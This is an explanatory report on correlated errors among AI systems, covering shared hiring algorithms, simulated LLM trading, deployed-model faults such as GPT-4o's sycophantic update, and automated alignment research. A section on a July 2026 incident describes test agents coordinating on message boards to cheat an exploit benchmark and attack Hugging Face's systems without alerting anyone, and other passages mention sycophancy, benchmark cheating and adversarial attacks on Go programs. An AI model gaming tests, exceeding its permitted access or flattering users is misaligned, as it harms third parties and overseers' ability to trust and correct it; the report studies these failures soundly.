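Kleinberg and Raghavan also found small losses in most of their examples. The loss was about 4% in one with three candidates and normally distributed errors. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm averaged 0.551 with the shared ranking and 0.552 with private ones. Larger losses are possible in theory. If some workers cost more than they produce, the total can be positive with the best choices but negative with the shared ranking. The Mallows model ignores how far apart the candidates' values are, so it can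 overstate the loss.

Some kinds of error don't produce the paradox. In the Plackett–Luce model, which picks candidates one at a time with probabilities that depend on their values, a second ranking of the same accuracy works equally well whether or not it is independent. With 15 candidates and errors that follow a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than the bell curve, a firm can even do better by copying its rival's ranking. The 2021 result shows that sharing an algorithm can cause a loss under plausible conditions, not that it always does.

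Later work puts an upper bound on the loss. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) describe a 2025 result by Kleinberg and colleagues for firms that can choose among several rankings, some shared and some independent. The best possible total welfare is at most twice what the firms reach by choosing for themselves, and the gap is usually much smaller. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) gives a tight bound for a similar hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

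Firms can also reduce the loss by using the shared scores differently. If every firm interviews the top-scoring candidates, they all compete for the same few people. *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) shows that the overall result can be much better when firms take their rivals' choices into account.

### What applicants gain and lose

Applicants don't necessarily lose when firms do. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2024) models a market with many firms and more applicants than jobs. Each firm sees an applicant's true value plus an error, which is the same at every firm if they share an algorithm and independent across firms if they use separate ones. Firms fill all their jobs, and in the final matching no firm and applicant would both prefer each other to what they have.

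In this model, every firm ends up with the same pass mark, and applicants choose their favourite among the firms whose mark they pass. When firms use separate algorithms, each applicant has several chances to pass, so the pass mark has to be higher than under a shared algorithm to fill the same number of jobs. The same number of people therefore go without a job in either case.

The settings of one of their simulations make the difference easy to calculate. True values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are jobs for half of the applicants. With a shared algorithm the pass mark is 0.5, and an applicant's chance of a job is equal to their true value. With separate algorithms and a very large number of firms, nearly everyone gets an error close to 0.5 from some firm. The pass mark then approaches 1, and the better half of the applicants get the jobs:

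| Applicant's true value | Gets a job, shared algorithm | Gets a job, separate algorithms | Gets their first choice, separate algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | nearly 100% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 60% | nearly 100% | 10% |
| 0.4 | 40% | nearly 0% | 0% |

With the shared algorithm, applicants who pass at one firm pass at all of them, so everyone who gets a job gets their first choice, which is why applicants gain on average. But an applicant with a value of 0.9 has a one-in-ten chance of rejection by every firm, while some people with lower values get jobs. Whether such an applicant should prefer the shared algorithm depends on how much they dislike risk. The firms lose, because the people they hire have an average value of 0.67 instead of 0.75.

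Separate algorithms benefit firms only if extreme errors are rare. Peng and Garg report in later work that when extreme errors are common, separate algorithms can end up matching applicants at random. They also simulated hiring with real data on people's incomes, using simple prediction models in place of random errors. In Texas, a market with five different models chose more accurately than all five single-model markets in 47 of 50 trials, compared with 19 of 50 in California. But in all 50 Texas trials, people hired in the single-model markets got better matches than those hired in the five-model market.

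### Rejection by every firm

An average gain may not satisfy an applicant whom every firm has turned away. Hedden and Raghavan raise and then answer this objection, which they attribute mainly to the philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors. An applicant whom one employer misjudges can normally try another, but the second application isn't a fresh chance if both employers use the same algorithm. Being shut out everywhere in this way is called systemic exclusion. Creel and Hellman (2022) consider it a problem even when the rejected people don't belong to any recognisable social group, so the objection is not only about discrimination.

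In a later manuscript, Creel bases the objection on contractualism, a moral theory that judges a system by whether the people under it could reasonably reject it. People whom every firm screens out could reasonably reject a shared algorithm if a cheap alternative would reduce exclusion rather than just shift it to others. Creel's preferred alternative is for firms to add some randomness to their screening.

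The writer Cathy O'Neil describes how Kyle Behm received one rejection after another and eventually learned that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. The algorithm seemed to have marked him down because of a mental health condition.

Two studies looked for this pattern. Bommasani and colleagues (2022) measured how far different machine-learning systems fail the same individuals, which they called outcome homogenization. According to *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026), these results support the hypothesis that systems built from the same components fail the same people more. Toups and colleagues (2023) extended the analysis to systems that companies had already deployed and again found homogeneous outcomes. Peng and Garg point out that neither study modelled a market in which firms have jobs to fill. The studies are therefore evidence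 that systems misjudge the same people, but not that more people end up without a job.

Different models trained on the same data can all reject the same qualified people. Cohen and colleagues consider a small group of qualified people who may be missing from the data. If one person in a thousand belongs to the group, a random sample of 1,000 people will contain none of them 37% of the time. If five firms train different models on a sample that misses the group, all five may reject its members, because nothing in the data distinguishes them. If each firm collected its own sample of 1,000, all five samples would miss the group only 0.7% of the time. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid such failures without more data. When the failure comes from randomness in training, training several models on the same data can help.

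### The résumé experiment

Kim and colleagues used the résumé ratings described earlier to estimate how many applicants would get no interview from any firm. In their simulated market, all the firms had the same job description, and each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each of the 20 firms used a randomly chosen language model, the figure was about 20%. It was slightly higher when the firms used models from a single company or the latest model from each company. If every firm used the same model, they would all interview the same quarter of applicants, and the other 75% would get no interviews.

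Twenty perfectly accurate models would also choose the same quarter of applicants and exclude the other 75%, so the 20% figure doesn't measure unfairness. The researchers note that some of the résumés may not have suited the job. The experiment does show that choosing among 20 models is very different from drawing 20 independent opinions, but it can't separate agreement on good judgements from agreement on mistakes. The earlier comparisons of different models examined that distinction more directly.

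Kim and colleagues then simulated a market with 60 applicants and 30 firms with one job each. The number of people without a job was now fixed, and the results resembled Peng and Garg's predictions. Judged by their own preferences, applicants did best when all firms used one model and worst when firms chose at random. Sending 30 applications instead of one made an applicant about twice as likely to get a job when firms shared a model, and about seven times as likely when they chose at random. A shared model therefore gives less of an advantage to people with the time and money to apply widely.

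Firms got the best results from the latest models, although these agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did. Using one randomly chosen model everywhere was the worst of the language-model options. Some firms may therefore have good reason to choose an accurate model over an unusual one. The evidence on quality comes from human ratings of only 30 applicants and 15 jobs.

### The critics' case

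Hedden and Raghavan argue that the comparison with crops has made monoculture seem worse than it is. Raghavan helped start the debate by co-writing the 2021 paper, so this is partly a reassessment. They consider a market in which algorithms make the whole hiring decision, reasoning that if this extreme form is fairly harmless, milder forms probably are too.

Their main argument is that a hiring market still fills its jobs, unlike a crop, which can fail completely. An applicant who came second at one firm may come first at the next, because the top applicant has already been hired. With a fixed number of jobs, the same number of applicants will be left out whether firms use one algorithm or many. People who expect a shared algorithm to leave more people unemployed tacitly assume that separate algorithms would create more jobs.

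A shared algorithm might still shut out a whole group. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs. A biased algorithm could rank all ten members of some group last, and 90 different algorithms seem much less likely to do so. But separate algorithms can leave people out without ranking them last. Someone who comes second on every list will get no job if each firm has a different favourite. If we know nothing about the algorithms, every set of ten people is equally likely to go without a job under either system. With three candidates and two firms, for example, a given candidate misses out in 2 of the 6 possible shared rankings and in 12 of the 36 possible pairs of separate rankings, a third in both cases.

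What we know about the algorithms can change this. If every algorithm is extremely biased against some group, a shared one is certain to exclude a group, but separate ones may not. If none has such a bias, a shared algorithm can't exclude a whole group, but separate ones can. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination may be easier to find and correct when the results depend on a single ranking.

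Hedden and Raghavan also consider the argument that separate algorithms give most applicants some chance of a job, while a shared one gives each applicant a chance of either 0 or 1. They reply that a fair system may have to take merit into account. If two people deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first is closer to those chances than tossing a coin.

A shared algorithm doesn't have to reject the same people every year. If its ranking changes so that different people are at the bottom, different people will go without a job. With separate algorithms, the same person can lose out even if every ranking reverses. For example, if two firms each hire one of three candidates, and one ranks them ABC while the other ranks them CBA, A and C get the jobs. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, A and C get the jobs again and B is still left out.

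Separate algorithms can collectively judge candidates better than a shared one, as in Peng and Garg's model. Hedden and Raghavan take this loss of information seriously, but they point out that separate algorithms would make many of the same errors, since they learn from overlapping data. A firm can also profit by looking for good candidates whom the shared algorithm has missed, and a vendor could combine many algorithms into one. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations with 1,000 candidates, a shared ranking based on the average of every firm's separate estimates found slightly better people than the firms did separately. An ordinary shared ranking, based on a single estimate, did worst.

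The objection they find most compelling is that a shared algorithm may stop learning. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may rate the person as weak and stop showing the profile, so it never collects the evidence that could correct the rating. They prove that when people repeatedly choose between two options and always pick the one that has done better so far, a group that shares all its information is eventually more likely to misidentify the better option than several groups that learn separately.

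Hiring forces some exploration, because firms can't all hire the same person. Separate algorithms still did better than a shared one in a simulation with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Pooling all the firms' initial information led to even better hires. Real platforms also experiment deliberately, which further weakens the objection to sharing one algorithm.

### A reply to the critics

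This argument depends largely on the number of jobs being fixed, and many decisions have no such limit. If three doctors use the same model to interpret a scan, a patient whose disease the model misses will get three wrong opinions. Doctors do not have a fixed number of diagnoses to give out, so there is no equivalent of the next firm hiring the runner-up. Hedden and Raghavan limit their claim accordingly, leaving medicine and criminal justice to future work and accepting that film juries with one shared ranking could give every award to the same actor.

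Combining many algorithms also requires the independent judgements that a shared algorithm tends to replace. Hedden and Raghavan admit that asking every hiring manager for an opinion might defeat the purpose of building the algorithm. Combining existing language models would be easier but help less, because their errors overlap. This overlap also weakens the case for separate algorithms, since firms that buy different models may get much the same judgement.

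The number of people without jobs also doesn't show who they are or how long they stay unemployed. In Peng and Garg's market, separate algorithms reject mainly the weaker applicants, while a shared one also rejects some of the strongest. A good algorithm would respond to new qualifications, as Hedden and Raghavan say, but it could still keep misinterpreting the same gap in someone's work history. That person would then face the same mistake in every application, which is the kind of harm Creel and Hellman had in mind. A person who is persistently misjudged by a shared algorithm still has a complaint, even though the critics are right that such an algorithm need not put more people out of work.

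Hedden and Raghavan call for studies of markets that have moved towards or away from a shared algorithm. Such studies could follow the same applicants before and after the change to measure how often these misjudgements last.

### Simulated financial markets

Financial markets also lack the limit that protects applicants as a group. When one firm hires a candidate, its rivals have to choose someone else, but when one trader sells, others can sell too, and their mistakes add up in the price. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) studied this with language models that traded in a simulated market in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*.

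They divide each trader's order into two parts. One is proportional to the gap between the current price and the asset's true value, and pushes the price towards that value. The other is the remainder. If these remainders are correlated, their average keeps some variance however many traders there are, just as the vote share of correlated voters does.

To estimate the correlation, Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and averaged five answers from each model to each scenario. The variance of a single model's remainder was 0.021, and averaging any number of models would leave at least 0.010, about half. More capable pairs of models had more strongly correlated remainders, and average scores on the MMLU-Pro exam explained 58% of the differences in correlation between pairs. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

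Seven models give only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent observations would be. Models that responded sensibly to the same price trend would also have correlated remainders, because the scenarios varied recent price trends and analysts' views as well as the gap. The result therefore shows that more capable models traded more alike, but not that they shared more mistakes.

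In the market itself, language models traded one asset alongside "noise traders", who bought and sold at random. The asset's true value started at 100, rose to 120 after a third of the 100 rounds and fell to 90 after two thirds. Each simulation used only one of three models. The more noise traders the models replaced, the more closely the price followed the true value. With no noise traders left, the average gap between the two was 1.33 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.69 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.10 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three. Ross and colleagues attribute Sonnet's larger gap to its smaller orders when the price was wrong.

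The danger appeared when all the traders read the same false information. In every round, they received eight comments claiming that the value shown to them was 25–30% too high and telling them to trade on a lower one. In a market of only language models, the average gap between price and true value was then five to seven times as large as with noise traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price in the right direction was 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet. With neutral comments, it was 100% for all three.

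The market runs don't establish that better models caused the larger failure, although the paper's title suggests it. The link between capability and correlation comes from the 64 scenarios. The runs with false information compared only three models, each run three times per setting. Ross and colleagues also didn't test a market in which each trader received different false information, so the failure could come mainly from the shared comments. People who all believed the same false report might also sell together.

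A simulation like this can show that a mechanism is enough to produce a failure under known conditions. The researchers knew the true value and could change one influence at a time, which nobody can do in a real market. The simulation can't show how often such failures would happen in real markets or how large they would be. Real markets have many related assets and traders who adapt, some of whom would have an incentive to bet against a price that had moved too far. Ross and colleagues say such features could make the effects stronger or weaker.

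They doubt that using models from several companies would be enough. In their analysis, mixing models can remove the correlation caused by a common design, but not the correlation caused by common information or by traders reaching their cash limits at the same time. They recommend that regulators measure how similarly groups of models behave, in addition to testing each model separately.

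## Faults that reached every copy of a deployed model

The traders in the simulated markets failed together because the researchers gave them all the same false comments. In products people use, a fault can reach many sessions at once through a new version of the weights, an instruction the developer puts in every prompt, or the software and machines that run the model. Developers have reported how far such faults spread and how long they took to fix.

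### An update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, but neither account gives the number who received such answers.

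The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the signal that had kept flattery in check.

OpenAI's update got through several layers of review. It did well in automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The A/B test shared a weakness with the training because both counted thumbs-up ratings, which people who enjoy flattery will give to flattering answers.

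By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it removed much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the instructions that precede every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days. OpenAI could correct all the copies together, but it needed an earlier version that worked.

### A habit that passed to later models

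OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that took much longer to remove. OpenAI's models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures often in metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. One goblin in an answer looks like a joke, so a single user had little reason to suspect a fault. OpenAI saw the pattern only when it counted words across conversations in response to complaints about the model's overfamiliar tone.

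A reward signal meant to encourage "Nerdy", a playful personality that users could select, caused ChatGPT's overuse of goblins. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions, making them about 78 times as frequent there as in other responses. OpenAI compared answers to the same task and found that the signal tended to score answers with creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked.

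OpenAI had applied the reward only to the Nerdy personality, but the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in answers without that personality. OpenAI says training can spread a rewarded style, especially when developers reuse a model's answers as training examples. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the examples used to train GPT-5.5. Copies of one model can therefore pass a habit to the next model.

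OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward signal that had encouraged creature words, and filtered the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, so it had the same habit. OpenAI added an instruction against creature words to the prompt of its coding tool, Codex. Such an instruction takes effect quickly but doesn't change the model's weights, so the words can return when users start Codex without it.

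### Faults outside the weights

Copies with identical weights can also behave differently if they run on different systems. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in August and September 2025. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Follow-up messages usually went to the same server, so some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing.

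The second fault made the model occasionally choose tokens that didn't belong, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The third appeared when Anthropic changed its code for selecting tokens, which exposed a hidden bug in the compiler that translates the code for Google's AI chips. Both faults arose in Anthropic's own service and did not affect the copies of Claude that customers reach through Amazon or Google.

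Because the three faults reached only part of the deployment, they did less damage but took longer to diagnose. They produced different symptoms at different rates, which looked like random variation in quality. Anthropic's tests also missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Redundancy would have helped with the routing fault, since a new request would probably have gone to a working server, but it would not have helped during the week GPT-4o was flattering users, because a repeated request would have reached the same weights.

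Faults can also enter through the product built around a model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from spring 2026 to three changes in its coding tool. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. Another had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour. The third added an instruction to keep messages short. In one test, this instruction lowered the scores of both Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%, so a shared prompt can make two different models worse at once.

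| Fault | What the sessions shared | Known reach | Time until the fix was complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery, GPT-4o | Weights | Users of GPT-4o in ChatGPT | About 5 days |
| Goblins, GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5 | Weights, then training data | Several successive models | Still in GPT-5.5's weights after 5 months |
| Misrouted requests, Sonnet 4 | Servers | 0.8% to 16% of requests | 44 days |
| Compiler bug, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Compiler | Some requests, and probably some for two other models | 10 days for Haiku 3.5 |
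| Less reasoning, Claude Code | Default setting | Users who kept the default | 34 days |
| Deleted reasoning, Claude Code | Product software | Sessions that had been idle for an hour | 15 days |
| Short messages, Claude Code | System prompt | Users of three Claude models | 4 days |

Most of the delay was in noticing and diagnosing the faults. The bug that deleted reasoning had passed several human and automated code reviews as well as tests. Anthropic later ran its review tool on the faulty code again, this time including more of the surrounding code. Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. This was a single check, so it doesn't show whether further copies of Opus 4.6 would also have missed the bug.

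### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit known software weaknesses, and intended each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and the attack grew out of those exchanges. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI to study the transcripts, and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

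About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and about 5% were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. METR couldn't rule out that a small number ran on other models.

Some of the shared behaviour arose without contact between agents. The test's developers estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way, and agents given such tasks began looking for ways to cheat. An earlier set of agents had used a message board, which OpenAI erased on 6 July by replacing the system that hosted it. This left in place the model's weights and the conditions that had led agents to post. New runs began the next day, and by the afternoon of 8 July agents were posting on a new board. About five hours later, another agent that did not know about this board started a second one.

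Messages on the board then led agents with a common tendency to act together. The share of the board's agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90% on 11 July, after one agent posted a method that worked. METR had a model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. The model labelled 97 as seeking access to the scoring program or information about it, 25 as following another agent's assignment and 21 as wanting to help the others. METR couldn't query the internal model the agents ran on, so it could not test what they would have done without a board.

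Much of this effort rested on the agents' false belief that a scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify answers obtained in the wrong way. They had worked out how to produce the answer that the test expected, and METR's understanding is that OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have submitted that answer at once. They took the belief from a paper about the test and repeated it to each other, so it is hard to tell whether they shared it because they read the same paper or because they influenced each other.

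The same agents did correct some of each other's mistakes. When one predicted the time of their machines' next restart, others quickly showed that the prediction was wrong. They could all observe the restarts, but an agent that submitted its answer stopped running and couldn't report its score. A few had tried to leave programs running that would send back information about the scoring, but METR found no sign that these answered the question. Without outside evidence, adding more copies couldn't correct the assumption.

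METR doesn't say directly why about 500 agents on the board did not join. Timing probably explains most of it, because agents came and went over five days and many would have stopped before the attack. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% took part. Refusals were rare, but copies of the same model did make different choices. METR describes one agent that judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another vetoed a proposal to email a dataset's owner, and the agent that had proposed it complied.

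No agent alerted a human, and only three to six considered it. If each of the 700 attackers had independently had a 1% chance of raising the alarm, the chance of at least one alarm would have been 99.9%. The silence suggests that nearly all of them had a chance well below 1%, or that something they shared stopped them. Some agents noted that they had no obvious way to report a problem, so their shared weights may not be the only cause.

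METR's analysis has a related weakness. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them, although copies of that model had joined the attack. They found that the model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing, and they could not rule out deliberate deception. They checked samples by hand but expect some errors remain.

The activity fell sharply early on 12 July, when many agents stopped at the same moment for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day. OpenAI later deactivated the internal model, which prevents any of its copies from running again under the company's control. This was faster than finding and stopping 700 separately trained systems would have been, but it came after the attack.

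### Why attackers value shared faults

An attacker who finds a weakness in one copy can use it against the others. Suppose that finding a weakness takes 1,000 hours. Attacking 500 organisations with entirely different systems would take 500,000 hours, while attacking 500 that run the same model might take little more than the first 1,000. The attacker can also prepare without alerting any victim, as is possible with invented package names that recur across sessions.

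Attackers also choose their inputs, so average accuracy is a poor measure of safety. An attacker facing the example model with 83% accuracy would ask only the questions that its copies get right 10% of the time. Voting would then make the system less safe, because an attack that works on each copy 90% of the time defeats a majority of five copies 99.1% of the time. The Gradient Institute warns that a single hostile prompt can make every agent built on a model fail together, though it offers an argument rather than a measurement.

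In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program to beat a fixed copy of KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Amateurs could beat this program, but it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Its best-known strategy was to let KataGo build a ring-shaped group of stones and then quietly surround it, which KataGo didn't recognise as a danger until it was too late. The strategy also worked against other strong Go programs. In early 2023, Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, used it to win 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play.

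KataGo's developers tried to fix this weakness by adding positions of this kind to its training. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested that defence and two others: repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same strategy. An update can reach every copy at once but may fix only one version of the weakness. The different type of network had a similar weakness, so switching designs did not guarantee protection.

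### Which faults come to light

These cases show that shared faults occur, but not how often. Companies decide which faults to describe, and none of these accounts includes a count of the updates that caused no trouble or the faults that nobody noticed. METR's investigation did not cover whether the July attack belonged to a wider pattern.

Kowal argues in *The Alien Mean* that people caught the goblins because they were strange, while a shared answer that seems reasonable may escape attention. In all the product faults described here, users could also compare the new behaviour with the old, which they can't do for a mistake present since a model's first release. OpenAI could count goblins without knowing the right answer to any question, but it couldn't count plausible wrong advice that way.

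## What shared errors imply for large populations of AI copies

Suppose a company gives 1,000 copies of a model one task each, and each copy has a 90% chance of doing its task correctly. On average, the copies complete 900 tasks correctly. Correlated errors don't change this average, because it is the sum of the individual chances, but they do change how far the actual result is likely to be from 900.

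If any two copies' results have a correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the number of correct tasks is the square root of 1,000 × 0.9 × 0.1 × (1 + 999ρ):

| Correlation between tasks | Standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.5 tasks |
| 0.01 | 31 tasks |
| 0.1 | 95 tasks |
| 0.5 | 212 tasks |
| 1 | 300 tasks |

If errors are independent, the company will almost always get between 870 and 930 correct results. If they are perfectly correlated (ρ = 1), it will get 1,000 correct results 90% of the time and none 10% of the time.

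This ρ is the correlation between copies' results on different tasks, so it can be much lower than the correlation between copies that answer the same question. Results on different tasks become correlated when the tasks depend on the same thing, such as an ambiguous instruction given to every copy or a false belief that every task relies on.

As with votes, ρ alone doesn't determine the chance that every copy fails. Suppose there is a 1% chance that one fault ruins all 1,000 tasks, and otherwise each copy independently succeeds about 91% of the time. The average is 900 successes and ρ is about 0.09. If the copies' common success rate instead follows a beta distribution with the same average and ρ, the chance that fewer than 100 tasks succeed is about one in a billion, rather than 1%. Planning for the worst case therefore requires knowing whether a single fault can affect every task.

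Four views about large populations of AI copies remain possible. The copies may be less useful as workers than their numbers suggest. Their shared errors may be a defect that people can repair. These errors may make AI more dangerous, and they may also limit what a hostile population of AIs could do. The four views are compatible, and they depend on different evidence.

### Copies as a workforce

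The 1,000 tasks were separate, but the steps of a research project or a long plan depend on each other. If a 100-step project fails whenever any step contains an uncorrected error, a copy that gets each step right 99% of the time will succeed 37% of the time. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors raises this to 90%. If the reviewer is another copy that catches only 20% of the errors because it is prone to the same mistakes, the project succeeds 45% of the time.

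The fullest published case for this worry is *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026). It concerns alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. One proposal is to have copies of each generation of AI gather evidence that the next generation is safe. Researchers would combine this evidence to estimate the chance that the new model is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the copies is trying to deceive anyone.

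They distinguish crisp tasks from fuzzy ones. A crisp task, such as writing code for an experiment, has a result that people can verify, so a copy's mistake can come to light when someone runs the code. A fuzzy task, such as judging whether a safety test on a small model is informative about a more capable one, has no clear standard of success. Reviewers have to rely on judgement, which copies of a model largely share.

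Combining the evidence is itself a fuzzy task. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* gives the example of ten papers that each suggest the new model isn't scheming, but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the model is scheming, and each paper would always be reassuring if the model were harmless and would be reassuring half the time if it were scheming. If the papers are independent, ten reassuring results reduce the chance of scheming to about 0.1%. If one shared assumption makes them all right or wrong together, they count as a single result, and the chance is 33%.

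Such dependence can be hard to detect because a group of papers can be dependent even when every pair in it is independent, as with the three voters in Chen's example. It can also appear suddenly. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every paper that assumed this was impossible fails at the same time. Using only a few key papers would make the dependence easier to understand, but an agent would probably have to choose them, and it could also choose wrongly.

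Bowkis and colleagues don't claim that people are good at fuzzy research. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a medium thought to carry light. Later experiments and theories corrected that mistake, as happens in many fields. In alignment research, however, a developer may release a dangerous model based on an optimistic estimate before anyone finds the error.

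They also expect agents' errors to be harder to find than people's, partly because agents share weights and training data. Another reason is that training on human feedback rewards work that human judges approve of, so the remaining errors will tend to be those the judges miss. Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file scheming_test.py and so reveal to the model under test what the test is for.

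These are reasons to expect a problem, but they don't measure its size, and they concern alignment research rather than every job that copies might do. The Gradient Institute warns more broadly about agents that agree, but it doesn't estimate how much shared errors would reduce a large workforce's output. Published support for discounting the number of copies is therefore limited, and it is strongest for work that nobody can check from outside.

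Errors can also accumulate when copies pass work along a chain. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and then answer ten factual questions about each version. Its accuracy fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Some of this loss probably came from the changes in style, which can leave out facts. The experiment also had no chain of different models for comparison, so it doesn't show that copies lose more than a mixed team would.

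### Shared errors as a repairable defect

The opposite view is that copies are unusually easy to improve, because a better prompt or corrected weights can reach every copy, whereas an employer has to retrain people one at a time. People's errors are also far from independent, so it is fairer to compare copies with real organisations, where people share habits.

The best evidence for this view comes from work that has an outside check. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes agents built with Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to reduce one fault in a model at a time, such as deception or flattery, by proposing further training. Their fixes were tested on public benchmarks. According to Anthropic, the best methods significantly reduced the faults across the ten types tested. The improvements carried over to a benchmark the agents had not used and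 to models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each on the same benchmarks, but their methods did worse than the agents' best ones.

Comparing people with the agents' best methods favours the agents, but it also reflects an advantage of copies. When a benchmark can pick the winner, each extra attempt adds a chance of success, and failed attempts use only computing time. But the benchmark has to be sound, and the researchers had to detect and exclude the 2.4% of cases that involved cheating. They chose the faults because people can measure them, and they don't claim that the results apply to the fuzzy tasks that worry Bowkis and colleagues.

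In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith is hopeful about some of the harder tasks too. He expects companies to put a lot of effort into making AI's work easier to evaluate, because difficulty in evaluating it would hold back many valuable kinds of automation. He also thinks a good deal of alignment research resembles normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. But he cautions that mistakes in other fields may do less harm than mistakes in alignment research, and that solutions may arrive too late if AI progress is very fast.

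Hammond and colleagues recommend using different agents and different underlying models, watching for correlated behaviour and introducing updates gradually. A gradual release limits the harm from faults that show up quickly. If a company first updates ten of its 1,000 copies, a fault that breaks every task will affect only those ten, but a mistake that nobody notices will still reach the other 990. The Gradient Institute also suggests treating unanimous agreement on an ambiguous or unfamiliar question as a warning sign. It acknowledges that making agents more varied may leave each of them less consistent or efficient.

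It is less clear whether people can make copies of one model vary enough. In the experiments on repeated answers, giving copies different prompts did little, while giving every copy a better prompt sometimes helped a lot. Tools that run code or look up a source can catch a mistake that every copy would accept. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, might make copies' errors differ more than prompts do. But fine-tuned copies start from the same weights, so they may keep the errors that the new examples don't affect.

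### Choosing alike and choosing differently

Instructing copies to differ is one way to spread them over a problem. Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works with 16 models and 301 people in the United States in *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*. They asked for answers on 12 open topics, such as a city, a colour or a letter of the alphabet. One group of people only had to name something valid. A second group could earn a bonus by matching an unseen partner's answer, and a third by giving a different one.

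The models received the same three kinds of instruction, without real money. Each answered every question 50 times in separate sessions, giving 28,800 answers in all. The researchers then calculated how often two randomly chosen answers matched:

| Goal | Two people | Two copies of one model | Two different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give any valid answer | 14% | 58% | 37% |
| Match the partner | 31% | 72% | 53% |
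| Differ from the partner | 4% | 27% | 9% |

Both people and models responded to the goal, but copies were much better at matching than at differing. A match rate of 27% is equivalent to copies choosing at random among fewer than four equally likely answers. The people's rate, 3.5% before rounding, is equivalent to choosing among about 29. Many copies searching a building for a fault without talking to each other would look in the same few rooms.

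Ballestero and colleagues explain this by showing that two copies that receive the same message and don't use randomness will always give the same answer. They therefore always succeed when the goal is to match and always fail when the goal is to differ. To differ reliably, the copies need randomness or some difference between them. Raising the temperature reduced matching under all three goals, which helped copies differ but made it harder for them to agree. Asking a model to list many valid answers and pick one at random also helped it differ. Telling it that its partner was an identical copy had little effect on average.

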